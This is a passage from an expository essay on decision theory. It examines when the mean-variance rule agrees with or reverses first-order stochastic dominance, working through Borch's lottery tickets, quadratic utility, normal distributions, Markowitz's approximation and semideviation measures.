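V dominates in the first two and W in the last two. In VWWV, V has both the highest outcome and the lowest, so neither dominates. WVVW is the same case with the names swapped. Dominance therefore ranks the pair with probability 4/6, or 2/3, which matches the formula.

For general n, this is a version of the *ballot problem*, a nineteenth-century question about how often one candidate stays ahead throughout the vote count. When two candidates receive n votes each, the first never trails in C(2n, n)/(n + 1) of the C(2n, n) possible counting orders (Beveridge and Calaway, 2026, *Approval Ballot Triangles and Strict-Sense Ballots*).

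A short argument counts the orders in which V does fall behind.

1. In any such order, find the first point at which the Ws are one ahead, and swap every V and W up to and including that point. The Vs gain one place overall, so the new order has n + 1 Vs and n − 1 Ws.
2. The swap is reversible. Any order with n + 1 Vs and n − 1 Ws must have a first point at which the Vs are one ahead, and swapping up to there restores the original.
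3. The number of orders in which V falls behind is therefore the number of ways to arrange n + 1 Vs and n − 1 Ws, which is C(2n, n + 1). This is n/(n + 1) of all the orders.

The probability that V never falls behind W is 1/(n + 1), and the probability that W never falls behind V is the same. If there are no ties, the two cannot both happen, so the probability that one of them happens is 2/(n + 1).

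This is small, but much larger than it would be if the comparisons were independent. V dominates W when its lowest outcome beats W's lowest, its second-lowest beats W's second-lowest, and so on. By symmetry, V wins each of these n comparisons with probability ½. Five independent comparisons would all go the same way only one time in sixteen. The actual chance is one in three, because a prospect that is ahead at one rank is likely to be ahead at the next.

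Near misses are more common than dominance. del Barrio and colleagues cite a 1949 theorem by Kai Lai Chung and William Feller that the number of ranks at which V is ahead is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n. Dominance occurs only when that number is 0 or n. With n = 100, one prospect or the other is ahead at 95 or more ranks about 12% of the time, six times as often as one dominates. In 1876 Francis Galton used such a count to answer a question from Charles Darwin about two samples of fifteen measurements. Only two ranks were reversed, which Galton thought was strong evidence of a real difference, but chance alone would produce two or fewer reversals three times in sixteen.

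Fried solves a different model, in which the list of outcomes is fixed and the probabilities are random. If every point in the triangle is equally likely, dominance ranks two random prospects with probability 2/3. With m outcomes the probability is 2/m, or 1/5 for ten outcomes. Both models compare prospects with no systematic difference in quality. If one prospect's outcomes come from a better distribution than the other's, dominance can be far more likely.

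### Choosing from a menu

A partial rule can still narrow a choice among many options. Suppose the options are X, Y, S and a certain payment of 4. X strictly dominates Y, and S strictly dominates the certain 4. Removing the two dominated options leaves X and S, the *undominated set*. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) uses dominance this way to select a set of options instead of a single one.

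Dominated options can be safely removed from a finite menu in any order. If Y is removed because X dominates it, and X is later removed because Z dominates it, then Z also dominates Y, by transitivity. A chain of ever-better options cannot return to its start, so on a finite menu it must end at an option that nothing dominates. An infinite menu may have no such option. If the menu consists of every certain payment below 10, a larger payment dominates each one, so every option is removed.

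An expected-utility maximiser with a strictly increasing utility function loses nothing by discarding the dominated options, because none of them could have been the favourite. However, an option can survive without being anyone's favourite. Consider three prospects:

- P pays 10 for certain.
- Q pays 0 or 20 with equal probability.
- M pays 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

Dominance does not rank any two of P, Q and M. If the utility of 0 is 0, the utility of 10 is v and the utility of 20 is 1, the expected utilities are v for P, 0.5 for Q and 0.5v + 0.2 for M. M beats P only if v is below 0.4, and it beats Q only if v is above 0.6, so every chooser prefers at least one of the other two to M. Pairwise dominance does not rule out M because neither P nor Q is better than M for every chooser.

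The undominated set can also be nearly as large as the menu. With ten prospects of a hundred random outcomes each, drawn as in the ballot model, each prospect dominates any other with probability 1/101. The chance that a prospect is dominated by at least one of the other nine is therefore at most 9/101, so on average at least nine of the ten are undominated.

Most decision theories would then use a further rule to choose among the undominated options. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) defends the view that no further rule is needed, and that an option is rationally permissible exactly when no other option on the menu stochastically dominates it. On this view, M is permissible if the menu contains only these three prospects. But if the chooser can also toss a fair coin to decide between P and Q, the menu has a fourth prospect, which pays 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. That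 prospect dominates M, so M is no longer permissible.

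## Where does the mean-variance rule fail on prospects that dominance orders?

Dominance ranks few pairs of prospects, but those pairs should be easy to rank, because everyone who prefers more to less agrees about them. The mean-variance criterion still fails to rank some of them, and the mean-variance score ranks some in the wrong order.

### What the criterion misses

Suppose X strictly dominates Y, and both have finite means and variances. X then has the higher mean, so the mean-variance rule never ranks Y above X. It ranks X above Y if X's variance is no higher than Y's, and otherwise it does not rank the two.

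X and Y from the earlier examples fall just on the wrong side of this line. Let H be the prospect halfway from Y to X, after probability has moved from 0 to 10 but before any has moved from 10 to 20.

| Prospect | Chances of 0, 10 and 20 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 10 | 60 |
| H | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 11 | 49 |
| X | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 13 | 61 |

Moving from Y to H raises the mean and lowers the variance, so the criterion ranks H above Y. Moving from H to X raises both the mean and the variance. X dominates both H and Y, but the criterion ranks it above neither, so improving H to X removes the ranking above Y that H had.

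If all three options are available, the efficient set consists of H and X, although nobody who prefers more to less has a reason to choose H. The option with the lowest variance is always in the efficient set, however little it pays (if several tie, the one with the highest mean is). For example, a coin toss that pays 100 or 102 has a variance of 1, and a sure payment of 0 has a variance of 0, so the mean-variance rule keeps both.

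This is tolerable up to a point, because the efficient set is only a shortlist and an investor doesn't have to choose the prospect that is certain to pay nothing.

### What the score reverses

If X dominates Y but has the higher variance, the score ranks Y above X whenever

λ > (mean of X − mean of Y) / (variance of X − variance of Y).

The right-hand side is the extra mean that X offers per unit of extra variance. It is 2 for the two otherwise identical coin bets, one of which pays double, 3 for X against Y, and only 1/6 for X against H. Because this ratio is always finite, any dominance ranking that the criterion misses will reverse when λ is large enough.

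### Refusing a free lottery ticket

Suppose a lottery ticket costs nothing and pays x with probability p, and otherwise pays nothing. Having the ticket strictly dominates not having it. Its mean is px and its variance is p(1 − p)x², so its score is

px − λp(1 − p)x² = px[1 − λ(1 − p)x].

Having no ticket scores 0. Once the prize x exceeds 1/(λ(1 − p)), the ticket's score is negative, so a chooser who follows the score refuses the ticket. If p is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, this happens for prizes above about 111.

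| Prize | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 36 | 1.64 |
| 50 | 5 | 225 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 10 | 900 | 1 |
| 200 | 20 | 3,600 | −16 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90,000 | −800 |

The score peaks at a prize of about 56 and then falls, so the chooser prefers a one-in-ten chance of winning 50 to the same chance of winning 100. A one-in-ten chance of winning 1,000 scores −800, the same as a certain loss of 800, so this chooser would pay almost 800 to avoid owning that chance, even though it is free.

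As with the coin bets, a smaller λ only moves the problem to larger stakes. At λ = 0.0001, the chooser accepts the ticket if the prize is 10,000 and refuses it if the prize is 12,000. Counting the chooser's total wealth instead of the gain from the ticket doesn't help either, because adding the same wealth to every outcome doesn't change the variances and so raises both scores by the same amount.

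A higher chance of winning can also lower the ticket's score. With a prize of 200 and λ back at 0.01, the score falls from −16 to −25 as the chance rises from 10% to 25%, and it stays negative until the chance reaches 50%. Cox (2008), in *Why Risk Is Not Variance*, builds a general proof on this kind of conflict. He argues that analysts of health, safety and environmental risks define risk by probabilities and consequences, rather than by variance as financial analysts do, because mean-variance choices violate the principle that a higher probability of a fixed gain is better, all else being equal.

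Charging for standard deviation instead of variance changes which tickets the chooser refuses. The ticket's standard deviation is x√(p(1 − p)), so with a weight of w on it the score is

x[p − w√(p(1 − p))].

The prize now multiplies the whole score, so the sign of the score depends only on w and p. If w is above √(p/(1 − p)), the chooser refuses the ticket however large the prize. For a one-in-ten chance of winning, that limit is 1/3. Even a chooser with a w of only 0.1 refuses every ticket with less than about a 1% chance of winning, including one that pays a billion.

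Cox does not need a particular formula for the score. It is enough that the chooser has a continuous indifference curve that rises from the origin, the point that stands for a certain payment of nothing. A short calculation shows why. For any positive mean m and variance v, there is a free ticket with exactly those values, with

p = m²/(m² + v) and x = m + v/m.

The curve connects getting nothing for certain to some combination of a positive mean and a positive variance. The chooser must regard the ticket with that mean and variance as no better than nothing, and must regard another free ticket, with the same variance and a slightly lower mean, as worse than nothing.

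### Borch's two tickets

The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch had published a more general version of this argument in 1969. He started from two different combinations of mean and standard deviation, (μ₁, σ₁) and (μ₂, σ₂), that an investor supposedly finds equally good. He then built two tickets with exactly those means and standard deviations. Both pay c with probability 1 − p. With probability p, one pays y₁ and the other pays y₂. In these letters, the formulas that *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* reproduces from Borch's note are

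c = (σ₁μ₂ − σ₂μ₁)/(σ₁ − σ₂)

p = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / [(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²]

y₁ = μ₁ + σ₁(σ₁ − σ₂)/(μ₁ − μ₂)

y₂ = μ₂ + σ₂(σ₁ − σ₂)/(μ₁ − μ₂).

Borch did not explain where they came from. Johnstone and Lindley derive them by writing equations for the means and standard deviations of the two tickets and solving all four together.

We can also see them on a graph with standard deviation on the horizontal axis and mean on the vertical axis. In the usual case, the combination with the higher mean also has the higher standard deviation. A ticket that pays y with probability p and a smaller amount c otherwise has a mean of c + p(y − c) and a standard deviation of (y − c)√(p(1 − p)). If we hold c and p fixed and raise y, both increase linearly, so the ticket moves along a straight line that starts at height c on the vertical axis and has a slope of √(p/(1 − p)). So we draw the line through the investor's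 two points, read c off the vertical axis and calculate p from the slope.

Suppose an investor is indifferent between a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 15 and a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of 25. The line through these points has a slope of 1, so the probability p of the higher payoff is ½, and it meets the vertical axis at −5, the lower payoff. One ticket therefore pays 25 or −5 at even odds, and the other pays 45 or −5 at even odds. Their variances are 225 and 625. If the score is the mean minus λ times the variance, both tickets score 4.375 at λ = 0.025. At λ = 0.04, the 25 ticket scores 1 and the 45 ticket scores −5, so the investor accepts the dominated ticket and refuses the one that dominates it.

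None of this depends on the numbers. Subtracting one prize formula from the other gives

y₂ − y₁ = [(μ₂ − μ₁)² + (σ₂ − σ₁)²] / (μ₂ − μ₁),

which is positive whenever μ₂ is higher than μ₁. The ticket with the higher mean always has the larger prize, and the tickets are otherwise the same, so it strictly dominates. (The free ticket is the case where μ₁ and σ₁ are both zero.)

The argument also holds for any other form of score that uses only the mean and the variance. Nakamura (2015), in *Mean-Variance Utility*, describes the underlying postulate that random variables with the same mean and variance should be equally desirable. Suppose such a score ranks a lower mean above a higher one because the lower mean comes with less variance. Borch's formulas give two tickets with these means and variances, and the ticket with the higher mean dominates. The score must still rank the other ticket higher,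 which reverses dominance. A score avoids this on every pair only if variance never outweighs a difference in means, however small, so it must rank by the mean and use variance at most to break ties.

### Do the indifference curves exist?

Borch went further, arguing that if no two different points can be equally good, every indifference curve shrinks to a single point and "it is impossible to draw indifference curves" in the plane of mean and standard deviation. He wrote that he would continue teaching mean-variance analysis but would warn students not to apply it in practice.

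Johnstone and Lindley rightly think this goes too far. The tickets prove that an investor cannot sensibly be indifferent between *every* prospect with a mean of 10 and a variance of 225 and *every* prospect with a mean of 20 and a variance of 625, but indifference may still be reasonable for some such pairs. For example, a prospect that pays 26.25 with probability 16/17 and loses 80 with probability 1/17 also has a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. Dominance does not rank it against the 25 ticket. It usually pays more, but an investor who would struggle to cover a loss of 80 might reasonably be indifferent between the two, or prefer the 25 ticket.

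So a point on the graph stands for many prospects, some much better than others. An indifference curve can still be sound if the prospects on offer are restricted so that these differences disappear. The economist Baron based his 1977 reply to Borch on this argument.

Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat had already answered Borch in 1969. Johnstone and Lindley report their argument that a risk-averse investor can be indifferent between two different points only if one has both the higher mean and the higher standard deviation, but that this condition does not guarantee indifference. Levy and Sarnat proposed removing every dominated option first, then applying mean-variance analysis to the rest.

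This does stop the investor from choosing a dominated option. But if the second stage uses the score, the choices need not fit together. Keep λ at 0.01 and consider three options:

- the free ticket with a one-in-ten chance of 200, which scores −16
- nothing, which scores 0
- a coin toss that wins or loses 30, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 900 and so scores −9.

If only the coin toss is offered, the investor declines it. If only the free lottery ticket is offered, the investor takes it, because dominance rules out declining. But when the investor can take either one or decline both, dominance again rules out declining, so the investor compares the ticket's score of −16 with the coin toss's −9 and takes the coin toss. Adding a free lottery ticket to the menu has led a supposedly cautious investor to accept a fair bet that they would otherwise refuse. The first stage corrects the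 choice between taking the ticket and declining it, but it doesn't change the ticket's bad score.

### Dividing by the mean instead

Some measures divide risk by the mean, so a prospect with a higher mean can have more spread without counting as riskier. The best known is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is closely related to the Sharpe ratio, which fund managers use to compare risk-adjusted returns. For the free ticket, it equals √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 for a one-in-ten chance. This formula doesn't depend on the prize, so a chance of winning 1 and the same chance of winning a million count as equally risky relative to their means.

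Aumann and Serrano (2006), in *An Economic Index of Riskiness*, show that the ratio of standard deviation to mean can rank gambles in the wrong order. One of their gambles loses 1 with probability 0.02 and wins 1 with probability 0.98. Another is the same, except that half of the winning probability pays 2 instead of 1. This change raises the mean from 0.96 to 1.45, but it raises the standard deviation proportionally more, from 0.28 to about 0.61. The ratio rises from 0.29 to 0.42, so by this measure the better gamble is considerably riskier.

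Variance divided by the mean also fails as a measure of risk, even when one gamble pays more than the other in both outcomes. Aumann and Serrano compare an even chance of −2 or 4 with an even chance of −1 or 17. The means are 1 and 8 and the variances are 9 and 81, so the ratio is 9 for the first gamble and a little over 10 for the second, which makes the better gamble look riskier.

They separate riskiness from desirability, and accept that a chooser may want the riskier of two gambles. But they object that no sensible notion of risk can make a gamble riskier just because it pays more. The objection is stronger when an investor uses the ratio to choose, because someone who wants the lowest ratio then takes the gamble that loses 2 or wins 4.

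The coefficient of variation can still predict behaviour. Weber, Shafir and Blais found that it predicts the choices of foraging birds and insects far better than variance does, though its advantage was weaker for humans. In *On the Coefficient of Variation as a Measure of Risk Sensitivity*, Cox (a different Cox) and Sadiraj reject it as a standard for rational choice because it violates dominance, but treat how well it describes behaviour as a question for experiments.

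### A ranking that dominance does not support

The mean-variance rule can also rank a pair of prospects that first-order dominance does not rank. Economists usually credit the standard example to Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy. In it, prospect J pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 100 with probability 0.2, while prospect K pays 10 with probability 0.99 and 1,000 with probability 0.01.

| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
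| Mean | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| Variance | about 1,568 | about 9,703 |
| Expected logarithm (base 10) | 0.4 | 1.02 |
| Chance of at least 10 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance of at least 100 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

J has the higher mean and the lower variance, so the criterion ranks J above K, and so does the score at every positive λ. Dominance does not rank them, because K is more likely to pay at least 10 and J is more likely to pay at least 100.

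A risk-averse chooser with logarithmic utility prefers K, valuing it as much as a certain payment of about 10.5, compared with about 2.5 for J. The mean-variance rule therefore does not capture every risk-averse person's preferences. J pays 1 four times out of five, so K will look attractive to anyone who would find it hard to manage on that amount.

A third option is a certain payment of 10. K strictly dominates it, because K always pays at least 10 and sometimes pays 1,000. But the criterion does not rank the certain 10 against either J or K, since it has a lower mean than both and no variance. Of the three options, the criterion eliminates K, because it ranks J above K, and keeps J and the certain 10.

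This is worse than an overlong shortlist, because the investor with logarithmic utility likes K best, then the certain 10, then J. Once the criterion removes K, this investor's best remaining choice is the certain 10, which K dominates. No single comparison reverses dominance, because the criterion never ranks the certain 10 above K. But when it compares each with J, it keeps the certain 10 and rejects K. It rejects K because of the chance of winning 1,000, without which K would be identical to the certain 10.

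### Gains that count as risk

About 99% of K's variance comes from the 1% chance of receiving 1,000. That payment contributes about 9,606 to the variance, while the payment of 10, which is only 9.9 below the mean, contributes about 97. J's payment of 1 contributes about 314 to J's variance. If we counted only the outcomes below the mean, K would be less risky than J.

A small change to a single payment makes the mechanism exact. Suppose a prospect pays y with probability q, and we raise y by a tiny amount d. The mean rises by qd. The variance changes by about 2q(y − mean)d, so it falls if y is below the mean and rises if y is above it. The score therefore changes by about

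qd[1 − 2λ(y − mean)].

This is negative when y is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. Past that point, raising the payment lowers the score, because the penalty for the added variance exceeds the increase in the mean. At λ = 0.01 the point is 50 above the mean, so the score for the one-in-ten ticket peaked at a prize of about 56, which is about 50 above the ticket's mean of 5.6.

If the penalty is w times the standard deviation, the turning point is 1/w standard deviations above the mean. The prize on the one-in-ten ticket is three standard deviations above the mean, whatever its size, so the limit on w is again 1/3.

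How much this matters depends on the investment. Suppose a share fund returns 7% a year on average and an investor scores it with λ = 1.5, writing returns as fractions. The turning point is then a return of about 40%. An ordinary fund seldom returns that much, so the score rarely misleads the investor by much. The score is a poor guide to the high-tech investments that Aumann and Serrano mention, which tend either to fail completely or to succeed wildly, because much of their value lies in outcomes that may lower the score.

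The obvious remedy is to stop penalizing gains. *Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences* describes preferences that roughly replace the falling half of the score's curve with a flat line. Other rules subtract from the mean a multiple of the *semideviation*, which measures only the spread below the mean. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* shows that these rules agree with dominance if the multiple is at most one. *Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* uses the same limit in a version that measures the shortfall in utility.

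The limit is necessary because gains can still count as risk indirectly. Winning no longer adds to the penalty, but a bigger prize raises the mean, so a payment of nothing falls further below it. The one-in-ten ticket has a mean of 0.1x and pays nothing 90% of the time, so its average shortfall is 0.09x. With a weight of 1.2 on the shortfall, the score is 0.1x − 0.108x, which is negative.

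## When can a rule built on mean and risk be trusted?

Borch's tickets show that any score that trades mean against variance will sometimes reverse dominance if it has to rank every possible prospect. But investors don't have to rank every possible prospect. Most defenders of mean-variance analysis restrict the utility function or the set of prospects so that the mean and variance are enough to rank them correctly. Other economists have kept the mean and changed the measure of risk.

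### Quadratic utility

An expected-utility maximiser needs only the mean and variance if the utility function is quadratic. Any risk-averse quadratic function ranks prospects in the same way as

u(x) = 2ax − x²

for some number a. The average of x² is the squared mean plus the variance, so a prospect with mean μ and variance σ² has an expected utility of

2aμ − μ² − σ².

This rises with the mean as long as the mean is below a, and it always falls with the variance.

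However, u rises only up to a. If a is 100, a payment of 150 has the same utility as a payment of 50. The function therefore makes sense only if no payment can exceed a. Johnstone and Lindley call this restriction particularly bothersome because the possibility of a high payoff makes a decision interesting.

Quadratic utility has odd consequences even below a. The free ticket that pays 200 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 20 and a variance of 3,600. Its mirror image, a bet that pays 40 with probability 0.9 and loses 160 with probability 0.1, has the same mean and variance. Someone with quadratic utility must therefore be indifferent between the two, even though the ticket cannot lose money.

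Such a person also becomes more cautious as they get richer, whereas most economists expect people to become less cautious. For example, if a is 100, they accept a bet with an even chance of winning 12 or losing 10 when their wealth is 30, but refuse it when their wealth is 50.

In his 1977 reply to Borch, Baron argued that if the choice of gambles is unrestricted, utility must be quadratic for expected utility to depend only on mean and variance. He then showed that Borch's argument always requires a payment in the range where more money lowers quadratic utility.

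Borch's tickets make this easy to check. One pays 25 or −5 at even odds and the other pays 45 or −5. The losing payments are equal, so the tickets tie only if 25 and 45 have the same utility. The function is symmetric around a, so a must be 35, halfway between them. The expected utilities are then

- 70 × 10 − 100 − 225 = 375 for the first ticket
- 70 × 20 − 400 − 625 = 375 for the second.

But 45 is above 35, so this investor would rather receive 40 than 45. If a is at least 45, more money is better across the whole range of payoffs, and the tie disappears. At a = 45 the expected utilities are 575 and 775, which is the order dominance requires.

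The means of the two tickets, 10 and 20, are both well below 35. Some textbooks require only that the mean be below a, but Johnstone and Lindley point out that every payment must be below a.

Baron's reply answers Borch's claim that indifference curves cannot exist, but it is less help to an investor who wants to use the curves, because few people have quadratic utility and many investments have no obvious upper limit.

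### Letting a coin decide

Johnstone and Lindley reach much the same limit without starting from a utility function. They assume a score that is continuous, rises with the mean and falls with the standard deviation. They also assume that a large enough increase in the mean can offset any increase in the standard deviation. Finally, they assume that someone indifferent between two prospects is equally happy to let a random device choose between them, which they call Buridan's axiom.

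The simple score violates this axiom. At λ = 0.01, a certain payment of 0 and a prospect with mean 10 and variance 1,000 both score 0. A coin toss between the two has a mean of 5. Its variance is 525, which is half of 1,000 plus 25 because the two means differ. The toss therefore scores −0.25, so the chooser prefers either prospect to the toss.

Obeying the axiom fixes the shape of the indifference curves. On a graph with standard deviation on the horizontal axis and mean on the vertical axis, each curve must be part of a circle centred on the vertical axis. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain 0 and a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 15. The formula in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* gives the radius as

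½ × (15²/10 + 10) = 16.25,

and the centre is at a mean of 16.25. The circle never reaches a standard deviation above 16.25, so nothing that risky can be as good as a certain 0, even with a mean of a million. This contradicts the assumption that a higher mean can always compensate.

Excluding every prospect whose mean is above the centre of the circle solves the problem. These circles are also the indifference curves of quadratic utility with a = 16.25, so the axioms lead to the same utility function. The axioms do not imply the stricter limit on individual payments, because they are stated only in terms of means and standard deviations.

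### Prospects with the same shape

Restricting the menu works for a much wider range of choosers. Suppose every prospect on it has the form

μ + σZ,

where Z is one fixed random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Statisticians call this a *location-scale family*, because its members differ only in where they are centred and how far they are stretched. The normal distributions form one such family and the uniform distributions another. Expected utility is the average of u(μ + σZ), and since the distribution of Z never changes, the result depends only on μ and σ, whatever the utility function. Broll, Wong and Wu (2013), in *Banking Firm and Two-Moment Decision Making*, credit this result to Schneeweiß in 1967 and Meyer in 1987, and use it to study how a bank should hedge against changes in interest rates.

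Borch's tickets show that a sensible-looking score can fail even within a location-scale family. Bets at even odds form such a family, with Z equal to 1 or −1. One ticket pays 10 plus or minus 15 and the other pays 20 plus or minus 25, so both belong to it. Meyer's result means that each chooser has a correct set of indifference curves over these bets, determined by the chooser's utility function. Curves drawn by eye may not come from any increasing utility function. Johnstone and Lindley trace this warning to Chipman in 1973 and complain that classroom teaching commonly ignores it.

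An even-odds bet with mean μ and standard deviation σ pays either μ − σ or μ + σ, so one bet dominates another when its mean is higher by at least the difference in standard deviations. A score that subtracts w standard deviations from the mean therefore never reverses dominance if w is at most 1. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that weights below 1 are safe for all symmetric distributions. At a weight of exactly 1, a bet can tie with one it dominates. For example, an even chance of 0 or 4 and an even chance of 0 or 2 both score 0.

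The mean-variance criterion can miss dominance rankings even when the distributions have the same shape. In an example equivalent to one in Wong (2006), *Stochastic Dominance Theory for Location-Scale Family*, one prospect pays an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and another pays one drawn uniformly between 1 and 3. The second always pays at least as much as the first, but it has twice the standard deviation, so the criterion leaves the pair unranked.

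### Why normal distributions are special

If two distributions are normal and one first-order dominates the other, both the mean-variance criterion and the score rank them correctly. One normal distribution dominates another only when their variances are equal and it has the higher mean. The criterion then prefers the higher mean, and so does the score at any λ, because it subtracts the same amount from both means.

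The criterion also ranks normal prospects that first-order dominance does not. For example, it ranks a prospect with mean 105 and standard deviation 10 above one with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Neither dominates the other, because their standard deviations differ.

A risk-averse person should still agree with the criterion. Subtracting 5 from every outcome of the first prospect and adding independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 300 gives a mean of 100 and a variance of 400, which is the second prospect. A risk-averse person who prefers more to less dislikes both the loss of 5 and the added noise.

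One prospect has *second-order stochastic dominance* over another when all risk-averse expected-utility maximisers who prefer more to less agree that it is at least as good. Equivalently, the area under its CDF up to any level is never larger than the area under the other's. Johnstone and Lindley cite Levy's proof that, for normal distributions, second-order dominance coincides with the mean-variance criterion. If the prospect with the higher mean also has the higher variance, risk-averse people can disagree about which is better, so the criterion rightly leaves the pair unranked.

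Even the simple score has an exact justification here. Suppose the utility function is 1 − e^(−κx), where the positive number κ measures how risk-averse the chooser is. A normal prospect is then as good as a certain payment of

μ − κσ²/2,

which is the mean-variance score with λ = κ/2.

The version that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation has no such justification. Halving a small normal risk halves its penalty under this score, but cuts it to about a quarter under a smooth utility function. A concave utility function can have kinks, but not at every level of wealth, so no expected-utility maximiser has this score's indifference curves over all normal prospects.

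How far an investor can trust the mean-variance rule depends on whether returns are normally distributed. One objection to assuming they are is that a random choice between two normal prospects is usually not normal. For example, if a company's profits have one normal distribution when it wins a lawsuit and another when it loses, the distribution of its overall profits may have two peaks.

Chipman and Baron partly answered this by noting that a risk-averse investor never needs to pick one of two assets at random, because they can split the money between them in proportion to the probabilities. Since the investor's utility function is concave, the utility of the split portfolio's payoff in every state is at least the weighted average of the two assets' utilities, so the split has at least as high an expected utility as the random choice. If the assets are jointly normal, the split portfolio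 is normal too. This argument covers randomisation by the investor but not the lawsuit, because nobody can buy a blend of winning and losing it. Johnstone and Lindley suggest that every stock may be a mixture of this kind, and compare much investing to a "mystery bet", in which a gambler pays for a bet on a random horse in a random race.

### Markowitz's approximation

In *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, Markowitz (2014) accepts expected utility as the standard and judges the mean-variance rule by whether a careful choice from the efficient set comes close to maximising it for a wide variety of risk-averse investors. He says that people who insist on normally distributed returns or quadratic utility mistake sufficient conditions for necessary ones.

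The idea is to replace the utility function near the mean with a parabola. If m is the mean return and v is the variance, then

expected utility ≈ u(m) + ½ u″(m) × v,

where u″ is the second derivative, which is negative for a risk-averse investor. For logarithmic utility of wealth, with the return R written as a fraction, this becomes ln(1 + m) − v/[2(1 + m)²]. The parabola can be a different one for each prospect, so the investor's actual utility function does not have to be quadratic. It only has to look roughly quadratic over the range of likely returns.

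Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, reviews the evidence. In 1979 he and Levy treated the past annual returns of each of 149 investment funds as its distribution of future returns, then compared each fund's true expected utility with an approximation based on mean and variance. The correlation across the funds was 0.997 for logarithmic utility and at least as high for most of the other utility functions they tried, but it was lower for three very risk-averse exponential functions.

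| Returns | Utility function | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 149 funds, annual | logarithm of 1 + R | 0.997 |
| 149 funds, annual | square root of 1 + R | 0.999 |
| 149 funds, annual | −e^(−3(1 + R)) | 0.949 |
| 149 funds, annual | −e^(−5(1 + R)) | 0.855 |
| 149 funds, annual | −e^(−10(1 + R)) | 0.447 |
| 97 single stocks, annual | logarithm of 1 + R | 0.880 |
| 97 single stocks, monthly | logarithm of 1 + R | 0.995 |
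| 19 portfolios of five or six stocks, annual | logarithm of 1 + R | 0.998 |

Levy and Markowitz dismissed the utility function in the worst case as "pathologically" risk-averse. An investor with that function would prefer a certain 10% return to an even chance of no gain or a gain of any size, however large. Single stocks are a more serious exception, because the approximation does worse for them even with logarithmic utility, which is ordinary. Their annual returns vary too widely for it to work as well. Holding only five or six stocks removes most of the problem.

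Later studies were mostly favourable. One found good approximations even for portfolios of ten call options, whose payoffs are far from normal, but another found poor approximations for investors who borrow heavily to invest. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński cite a 1972 study by Porter and Gaumnitz of more than 900 randomly selected portfolios. The mean-variance efficient set was similar to the second-order dominance efficient set. The main difference was that the mean-variance set kept some portfolios with low means and low variances that second-order dominance eliminated.

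The free lottery ticket shows where the approximation fails. Suppose we offer a person with logarithmic utility a one-in-ten chance of a prize, and set the utility of their current wealth to 0, so that refusing the ticket also has utility 0.

| Prize as a multiple of wealth | True expected utility | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0182 | 0.0181 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.240 | −0.432 |

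The approximation's error is under 1% when the prize is worth a fifth of the person's wealth. When the prize is worth twice their wealth, the approximation captures about half the benefit, and when it is worth ten times their wealth, following the approximation means refusing a free ticket. A high correlation across diversified funds is good evidence that the approximation works for such funds, but little evidence that it works for prospects like this one.

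Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, approximates utility to second order around the wealth that the investor would have with no risky assets. The resulting portfolio holds risky assets in the same proportions as Markowitz's, without assuming quadratic utility or a special family of return distributions. Extending the approximation to include asymmetry in returns hardly changes those proportions. In related work, Whelan finds that portfolios chosen with the second-order approximation achieve at least 95% of the utility gain from numerically optimised portfolios.

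### What additivity implies

A quite different defence starts from how people might value several risks at once. A *certainty equivalent* is the certain payment that a chooser finds exactly as good as a prospect. Pomatto and colleagues ask what a rule for certainty equivalents must look like if it meets three conditions:

1. A certain payment is worth its own amount.
2. Spreading out a prospect's outcomes without changing the mean never makes it worth more.
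3. Two independent prospects held together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone.

They prove that the only such rules are the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ zero or positive. These rules meet the conditions because means always add up, and so do the variances of independent prospects. The third condition is useful, for example, to an insurer that wants to price each independent policy without looking at the others.

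None of the three conditions requires a prospect to be worth more when it pays more, except when the payment is certain. If we require agreement with first-order dominance instead of the second condition, λ must be zero, and the mean is the only rule left.

The proof uses the fact that if X has a higher mean than Y, some independent noise Z makes X + Z dominate Y + Z. By dominance, X + Z is worth at least as much as Y + Z. By additivity, subtracting the value of Z from both sides shows that X is worth at least as much as Y. The same argument shows that X is worth no more than a certain payment slightly above its mean and no less than one slightly below it. These payments can be arbitrarily close to the mean, so X must be worth exactly its mean.

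According to the theorem, an additive rule cannot be both risk-averse and consistent with dominance if it puts a finite value on every prospect whose mean, variance and higher moments are all finite, including some with very heavy tails. If every prospect has a lowest and a highest possible outcome, however, exponential utility gives a certainty equivalent that is additive, risk-averse and consistent with dominance. With κ = 0.02, which corresponds to λ = 0.01 for normal prospects, the certainty equivalent of the one-in-ten ticket for 200 is about 5.17, while its mean-variance score is −16. Additivity is therefore a good reason to use the mean-variance score only if the chooser must also put a finite value on prospects with heavy tails.

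### Penalising only the shortfall

The *absolute semideviation* of a prospect is the average amount by which it falls short of its mean, counting outcomes above the mean as a shortfall of zero. The common states from the definition of dominance show why subtracting the semideviation from the mean is safe when its weight is at most 1.

Suppose X dominates Y, and arrange the two so that X pays at least as much as Y in every state. Let d be the amount by which X's mean exceeds Y's. In any state, X's shortfall from its own mean can exceed Y's shortfall by at most d, because X's mean is higher by d and its payment is no lower. X's average shortfall therefore exceeds Y's by at most d. With a weight of 1 or less on the average shortfall, moving from Y to X raises the penalty by no more than it raises the mean.

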